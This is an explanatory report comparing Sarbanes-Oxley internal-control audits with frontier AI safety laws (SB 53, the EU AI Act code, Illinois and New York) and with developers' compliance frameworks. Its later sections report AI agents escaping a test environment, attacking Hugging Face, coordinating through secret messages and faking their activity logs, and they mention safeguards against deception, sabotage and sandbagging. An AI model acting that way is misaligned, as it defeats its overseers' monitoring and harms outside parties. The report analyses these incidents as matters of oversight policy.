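Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, observed in 2003 that business leaders had become cautious about major new investments. William Donaldson, then chairman of the SEC, worried that the Act would cause a "loss of risk-taking zeal." Two studies seemed to confirm this, finding that US companies cut investment and held more cash after 2002 relative to foreign companies. One study used British companies for comparison, and the other used British and Canadian ones.

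Albuquerque and Zhu (2013) tested the claim by comparing companies on either side of the $75 million line, as Iliev had. Investment fell about as much at small companies that did not have to comply with Section 404 as at those that did, and the decline had begun by 1999. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the comparisons with other countries probably captured a longer American trend unrelated to the Act.

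The evidence of harm is stronger for companies that depend on research. Cunningham cites one study that found fewer patents at companies subject to attestation, and another that found young companies cut research spending both before and after attestation applied to them, with no improvement in their accounts. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company told the GAO that attestation would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. The company had an incentive to make the requirement sound expensive, but a business with no sales has to pay for attestation with money raised for research.

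### Who earns the money

Auditors receive the most visible share of compliance spending. By 2012, companies with a market value below $10 billion paid an average of $350,000 for attestation, about 30% of their total audit fees, according to Coates and Srinivasan. Cunningham reports that 3,795 filings in 2014 came with an auditor's opinion on controls. Multiplying the average fee by the number of filings gives roughly $1.3 billion a year, and the true figure is probably higher because the biggest companies pay more.

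Sarbanes-Oxley also banned auditors from selling many services to companies whose accounts they audit, including designing financial systems and running internal audit. Fees for such non-audit services fell from about 51% of what clients paid their auditors in 2002 to 21% in 2005. Audit firms now sell this kind of work mainly to companies that another firm audits. One large firm might audit the manufacturer's controls while a rival helps the manufacturer write them down, and the two could swap roles at a competitor. The ban stops auditors from checking their own work, but audit firms as a group still have more to sell whenever companies add controls.

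Cunningham made a broader version of this argument in 2004, saying that controls appealed to auditors as a way to diversify, because auditors could both design and test them, and that the profession encouraged more controls as part of its business strategy. Audit firms clearly have a financial interest, but that does not prove they caused the growth. Companies bought a lot of help in the first years because a new law required work that few had enough staff to do.

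Consultants and outsourced testers, some in countries where labor is cheaper, do much of the remaining paid work. They interview staff, write control descriptions, and pull samples of invoices before the auditor arrives. Software companies sell systems that store the descriptions, assign tests and keep the evidence, and professional bodies offer training and credentials such as Certified Internal Auditor. Companies preparing to list also buy help, since they may need controls that they never had to show anyone. Deloitte and EY both sell help with this preparation. Deloitte calls it "one of the more significant undertakings" for a company going public, and EY advises planning years ahead.

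By 2014, the PCAOB had also grown to more than 600 staff and an annual budget of $180 million. Its budget was about a sixth of the SEC's and had been growing about three times as fast.

However, the number of filings with an auditor's opinion on internal controls fell 17%, from 3,795 in 2014 to 3,142 in 2020, so auditors could have increased their revenue from this work only by charging each remaining client more. If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal, the 1,596 newly exempt companies would save about $323 million a year in outside fees, based on the agency's estimate of $202,500 each. Most of that money would otherwise go to auditors.

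### Why companies rarely remove a control

The 2004 auditing standard treated a missing or poorly documented control as a deficiency, but not an unnecessary one. If the manufacturer had two people check the same invoices, the auditor had no reason to object, and the second check might protect the company if the first one failed. To remove it, the company had to rewrite the process description and persuade the auditor that the remaining controls were enough. The 2007 standard reduced the pressure to keep unnecessary controls but did not give anyone a strong reason to remove them.

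Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect. Critics had predicted that the Act would be a "litigation time bomb," and at a small sample of companies, the median premium for insuring directors and officers rose by more than 150% between 2001 and 2004. Shareholder lawsuits rose after the Act but soon fell back to their earlier level, and settlements dropped sharply from 2007, according to Coates and Srinivasan. But companies had already built procedures to protect the people who sign. The law requires only the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the accounts, but EY's guidance for companies preparing to list, which Cunningham paraphrases, also describes quarterly certifications from the employees responsible for individual controls. At the manufacturer, a warehouse supervisor might sign a statement about delivery records to support the chief executive's certification of the accounts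 as a whole.

These signatures may prompt the supervisor to look at the records, or they may only give the chief executive someone to blame. In either case, an executive who abolished them would give up a defense to save a few hours.

Inspections affect auditors similarly. A partner who fears a bad result tests more controls and asks the client for more records. Auditors, finance executives and audit committee members told the GAO that inspectors had found more low-level issues and required more documentation. The PCAOB replied that its standard has not changed. Both accounts can be true, because firms can learn from each round of inspections to do more under the same standard.

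The manufacturer's position can be put in numbers. Suppose it is worth $500 million and considers dropping a second check of 400 invoices, which takes 33 hours a year and costs $3,300. The check has never caught an error, but dropping it might raise the chance of a material weakness by a tenth of a percentage point. Share prices have fallen by about 0.95% on average after such disclosures, which for this company would be $4.75 million:

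expected cost of dropping the check = 0.001 × $4.75 million = $4,750

Keeping the check is cheaper this year. The same reasoning applies to every other check of this kind, so a company can end up with hundreds of controls that each seem worth keeping, while nobody asks whether staff would catch more errors by spending the time elsewhere. Some of these controls may be substantive, since even a check that rarely finds anything can deter a dishonest clerk.

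### More hours, but not necessarily more box-ticking

The available figures show compliance hours growing in some cases, but they do not establish that checklists caused the growth. The increase from 3,000 to 8,000 hours comes from a single company. KPMG's 11,800 hours are an average for one year, and fewer than half of its respondents (40%) reported that costs had risen over the previous year. Protiviti found no significant fall in hours between 2009 and 2019 and an increase up to 2022, but companies also opened new sites, bought businesses and moved their records to new software. Staff could be using the extra hours to collect more signatures or to investigate more of the discrepancies they find.

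To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know how many controls companies add and retire each year and how many errors each control catches. A control that takes more time every year but never changes what anyone does would be evidence of box-ticking. Auditors identified 60,000 controls in the case Vo described, which suggests excess in the first years, but one extreme case cannot show a trend.

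Automation could change both the cost and the number of controls. The GAO reported in June 2025 that companies had invested heavily in artificial intelligence, machine learning and cloud software to support Section 404 work. Software can compare all 400 of the manufacturer's large invoices with the orders and delivery records and flag mismatches for the finance director, instead of drawing a sample of 25 payments. But auditors have to test a new system in its first year, which raises their fees. Protiviti, which sells control services, expects costs to fall as the systems mature, though the GAO reported no measured savings.

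There are some signs that the process has become smoother since then. In *Calmer Audits, Higher Bar*, Willis (2025) reported far fewer last-minute requests from auditors in 2025 than in previous years, based on an informal poll by Protiviti, where he is a managing director. He also said that regulators continued to expect more in familiar problem areas. Fewer late requests make life easier for finance staff, but they are not evidence that companies spend less or catch more errors, or that AI caused the change.

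Cheaper testing could increase the number of controls. If software cuts the manufacturer's second invoice check from 33 hours to one, the check costs $100 a year instead of $3,300, and the company has little reason to drop it. The company could then run 33 such checks for the original $3,300. Any improvement in its accounts would depend on someone having time to investigate what the software flagged.

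## What the California and EU laws require AI developers to document

An auditor can test the manufacturer's payments by comparing them with invoices and delivery records. Nobody has an equally settled way to test whether an AI model is safe to release, so California and the EU have largely left developers to choose their own methods, write them down and report what they find. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

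Both laws build on what companies were already doing. The major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislature found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that state bills close to industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed.

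### Who must comply with SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model," meaning a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers," which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer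 or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. These limits serve roughly the same purpose as materiality in accounting, except that the legislature wrote the numbers into the statute.

### The published framework

Every large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

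The law lists the subjects developers must cover but lets them decide what to say about each. It does not set a danger threshold or require any particular test. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes even the item on outside assessors as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate."

Once a developer has published its framework, however, it can face a penalty for not following it, so the wording matters. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and another promises to run "appropriate" tests. If both skip the biological weapons test, the first has plainly broken the law, while the second can argue that it judged the test unnecessary.

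### Reports to the public and the state

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model.

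Models that a company uses only internally need no transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public records requests.

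Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the law's narrow definition, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The developer must report that even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential too, but from January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

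Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

These rules lack Section 404's central requirement, that a company disclose material weaknesses in its controls. Suppose a large developer's framework says that two senior employees must approve any access to unreleased model weights. The developer discovers that one team has skipped the second approval for four months, although nobody copied the weights. Like the manufacturer's unsigned payments, this control failure has not yet caused any harm. If the manufacturer's failure amounted to a material weakness, it would have to say so in its annual report. The AI developer has broken its framework and could face a penalty, but SB 53 gives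 it no general duty to tell anyone. The lapse is not a critical safety incident, and a transparency report covers a particular model's risks, not the state of the company's controls. The developer may stay silent about the lapse as long as it makes no materially false or misleading statement about following its framework.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee might report the lapse instead. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. An engineer who works on something else and notices the missing approvals would have to rely on California's general whistleblower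 law.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for employee reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that filing a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law penalizes large developers for not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or not following their own framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Only the attorney general can sue to collect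 it. Enforcement of Section 404, by contrast, relies on investors and shareholder lawsuits as well as a regulator.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers (Ziosi 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to check their claims. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can sue, but the law does not authorize any agency to test a model or routinely inspect a developer's records. The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluating AI systems.

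### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than California's. The strictest EU rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can designate smaller models they consider equally risky. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had passed California's threshold and about 15 more fell between the two. Both counts exclude models whose training compute outsiders could not estimate. The EU also asks developers to consider harms that SB 53 does not cover, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

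The Act calls these "systemic risks" and requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties are in addition to the technical documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. The Act describes the four duties only broadly, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted with companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers may sign the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that do not sign must show it some other way.

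Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must write two main documents. The first is a framework, similar to California's, that sets out how the company will identify systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will use. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, noting any departures, such as the skipped approvals on model weights, and the reasons for them.

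The second document, the model report, covers a particular model and goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. In it, the developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment. The model report resembles a management report under Section 404(a) more than anything in SB 53 does, because the developer has to reach a conclusion and defend it. But management's conclusion about its accounting controls is public, whereas the code requires developers to publish only summaries of the framework and model report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

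Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that even this weakened requirement was hotly disputed. Companies said that it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework."

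Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to decide who in the company oversees systemic risk at board level, who manages it day to day, who monitors those managers, and who provides assurance that the process works. The code suggests giving the assurance role to someone like the head of internal audit, who would report to the board or another independent body and draw on outside assurance where appropriate. Internal auditors and audit committees do similar work under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the code does not require an outside auditor to sign an opinion for the board, and the public does not see the assurance that the board receives.

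Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to fix a problem. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. Models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

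### How the two laws compare with Section 404

| | Section 404 | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Expert bodies write frameworks for controls; the PCAOB writes audit standards | Each developer, on subjects the law lists | Each developer, within the commitments in the code |
| Who assesses? | Management, every year | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
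| Who checks? | An outside auditor at larger companies; the PCAOB inspects auditors | No routine outside check | The AI Office, which can test models |
| What is public? | Management's conclusion and the auditor's opinion | The framework and reports on released models, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| What is punished? | False reports and certifications; inadequate controls | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | Breaches of the Act's duties |
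| Must a weakness be disclosed? | Yes, to the public, if material | No general duty; large developers must summarize the results of risk assessments | Not to the public in general; the AI Office can demand the records |

SB 53 is stricter than Section 404 in one respect. A large AI developer that departs from its framework breaks the law even if the departure was harmless, while a company can change or ignore its own written accounting procedure as long as its controls remain adequate overall. But SB 53 sets no standard of adequacy for the framework itself, whereas the 1977 law behind Section 404 sets one for accounting controls.

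### Outside audits in Illinois

State lawmakers have tried repeatedly to add an outside check. California lawmakers wrote one into SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report critical incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lacks whistleblower protections, which lawmakers removed from an earlier version.

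Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act uses the same basic template as the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must register with the state from a year earlier, and the state can charge them fees to cover its costs.

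The audit resembles attestation under Section 404(b) in several ways. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied," describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

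This would partly close the gap in SB 53. An auditor who found the missing approvals and judged them material would have to describe them, and the developer would have to publish that finding. But the public might learn little, because the developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, and a lapse in guarding model weights is a cybersecurity matter. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also exempted auditors' working papers from public records requests if they reached the state.

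The larger difference from Section 404(b) is that the Illinois law creates no equivalent of the PCAOB to set auditing standards and inspect auditors. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but accountants wrote those standards for financial statements. The standards offer little help in deciding how many tests would show that a safeguard against biological misuse works. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay until 2028 gives them about a year and a half to prepare.

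### California's plans for verification

California began to fill this gap in 2026 with two laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The PCAOB also registers auditors and sets rules for their conduct. In addition, it carries out inspections, which seem to have made control audits more rigorous, but the state's summary of the two laws includes no equivalent inspections.

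Neither law appears to make frontier developers hire a verifier, since California later proposed mandatory outside oversight as a new requirement. The proposal came out of an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. The order revived the "kill switch" idea from a 2024 bill that Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

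The resulting report appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

- the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers
- developers undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- developers report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for containing or shutting down a model
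- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The first recommendation would change SB 53 the most, because developers could no longer choose the standard they have to meet. It would also go further than Section 404, which lets companies choose their own controls. None of the recommendations is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

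In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Measure | Status | Outside check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force and enforceable | The AI Office can test models; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | None required |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit a year later | Annual independent audit |
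| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Rules for verifiers and auditors |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | Mandatory testing and verification |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Donald Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws, CSIS reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress preempts it or a court blocks it.

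Two drafts in Congress would override state laws but impose federal duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would be affected because the preemption covers laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Illinois law, which the draft would suspend, requires outside checks less often.

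*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft has not become law. California can already let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. The earlier version of the Illinois bill would have accepted federal compliance only if the federal rules also required independent audits.

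## How AI developers have met these duties so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the framework that SB 53 requires, and both also keep a separate, voluntary safety policy. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. According to state officials, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The public learned about this and similar incidents because companies chose to disclose them, journalists found them, or the state investigated.

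### One framework for the law, another for the company

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that a model sabotages its developer or escapes control. Much of it is based on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has used since 2023 to guide decisions about developing and releasing models.

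Anthropic kept its scaling policy separate from the legal document. It said the scaling policy would remain a "voluntary safety policy" describing what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

The separation matters because SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking the framework they publish under the law. Suppose a developer's voluntary policy promises to stop training any model that reaches a certain level of danger, but its legal framework promises only suitable safeguards. If the developer adds safeguards and keeps training, it has broken its voluntary policy but probably not its legal framework. Anthropic argued that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensifies, but this is true only of commitments they include in the legal framework.

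Keeping two documents also has a benefit, because a single document might end up weaker than the voluntary policy it replaced. If every promise in it carried a possible $1 million penalty, a company's lawyers would have reason to remove the most ambitious ones.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar split on May 28, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework and said its older Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document serves as both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code.

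### What changed in OpenAI's promises

The Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk and says what OpenAI must do when a model reaches it. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, sets out those terms. The main differences from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are in what follows once a model is dangerous:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
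|---|---|---|
| Highest level of cyber risk | "Critical": without human help, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal | "Tier 3": almost the same definition |
| Response at that level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit promise to halt development; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
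| Response one level below | Specific protections, including some against models that behave deceptively when staff use them heavily inside the company | "Appropriate" safeguards, tailored to the model and how OpenAI deploys it |

OpenAI writes in the new framework that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it might withhold approval if the risk is not acceptable, but it is weaker than a promise to stop. OpenAI also uses what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide what is acceptable and whether a model has reached a new tier.

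The new framework has three tiers for loss of control, ranging from a model that deceives people only when heavily prompted to one that can evade human control in ways that monitoring doesn't reliably catch. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially, except where they cover the risks of AI improving itself. It says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

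OpenAI's commitments about procedure are firmer. It will reassess the framework at least once a year, take material changes to a board committee, and publish the reasons for them within 30 days. Every six months it will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. If it finds that it has not met its commitments under the EU code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. The laws and the code require much of this, so they seem to have made the process more regular, but the promise to halt development remains in a voluntary document.

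OpenAI did not withdraw that promise, and it says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices." But it names only the newer one as its SB 53 framework, so the state would probably find it hard to penalize the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute over SB 53 arose before OpenAI published the new document. In early February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release such a model without safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported.

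The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without some of those safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that this broke SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

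OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests that approximate it.

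The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led other models at completing tasks on its own, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's critics have the stronger argument about timing. A company invites suspicion when it explains away a safeguard in the same report that announces the release, even if its reading is right. But OpenAI had also been cautious in rating the model High, since it wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. If it had rated the model lower, nobody could have accused it of skipping the safeguards. A law that penalizes companies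 for breaking their own rules therefore gives them some reason to rate models lower or to write looser rules.

The same complaint would be harder to prove under the framework OpenAI published in May, because its wording is looser and the company could argue that it had judged other safeguards "appropriate." There is no evidence that the complaint led to the change. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

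### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The models ran as large numbers of agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Trying to steal the answers to the test, agents found an unknown flaw in the sealed test environment, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

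Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

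At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A loss of control is reportable only if someone is killed or injured, and there were no reports of deaths or injuries.

The faked logs are a harder case, because deception to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, unless a test was designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so the logs were arguably reportable. But the state official responsible did not read the law that way, so it is hard to blame OpenAI for not reporting them.

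The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is sensible as a general rule, but this incident involved two of the dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The law requires developers to plan for such behavior, but they may not have to report it to the state if nobody is hurt.

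Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI did, and none of those triggered SB 53 either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Not all of them were escapes, since Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems after staff accidentally gave them internet access during testing (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

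### How the public found out

| What became public | When | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI chose to disclose it, after Hugging Face had told the company |
| Incidents at Anthropic and Meta | Days later | The companies chose to disclose them |
| How the agents worked together | August 2026 | OpenAI staff described it at a security conference, and OpenAI let in outside investigators |
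| Agents' hijacking of a German website in May | After the Hugging Face disclosure | Reuters reported it |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | November 2026 | OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which included it in a lawsuit |

None of these disclosures came from an incident report under SB 53. Developers may have filed other reports, but the law keeps them confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

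Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI limit what outsiders could examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August. OpenAI restricted its scope to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Their report therefore deals mostly with what the agents did and contains very little about how the company was managed. Calvin said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it."

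State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California would have been better prepared under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress when he said this and had an obvious interest in being proved right. An annual audit could also have missed a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. But SB 1047 would have given OpenAI less freedom to decide whether an outside check took place. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

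In a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step and conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed company frameworks should be.

### Whether OpenAI had promised to stop

Critics could cite specific commitments in OpenAI's published policies. Calvin and Johnston said in July that the models behind the attack seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would put the required safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was carrying out a review with outside advisers and would publish the results.

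Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute the rating. One part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels," and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. But a model also qualifies, regardless of how severe the flaws are, if it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to, so OpenAI would have to argue that the target was not well defended or that the agents' methods were not new.

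Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could not excuse missing safeguards by saying the models lacked long-range autonomy.

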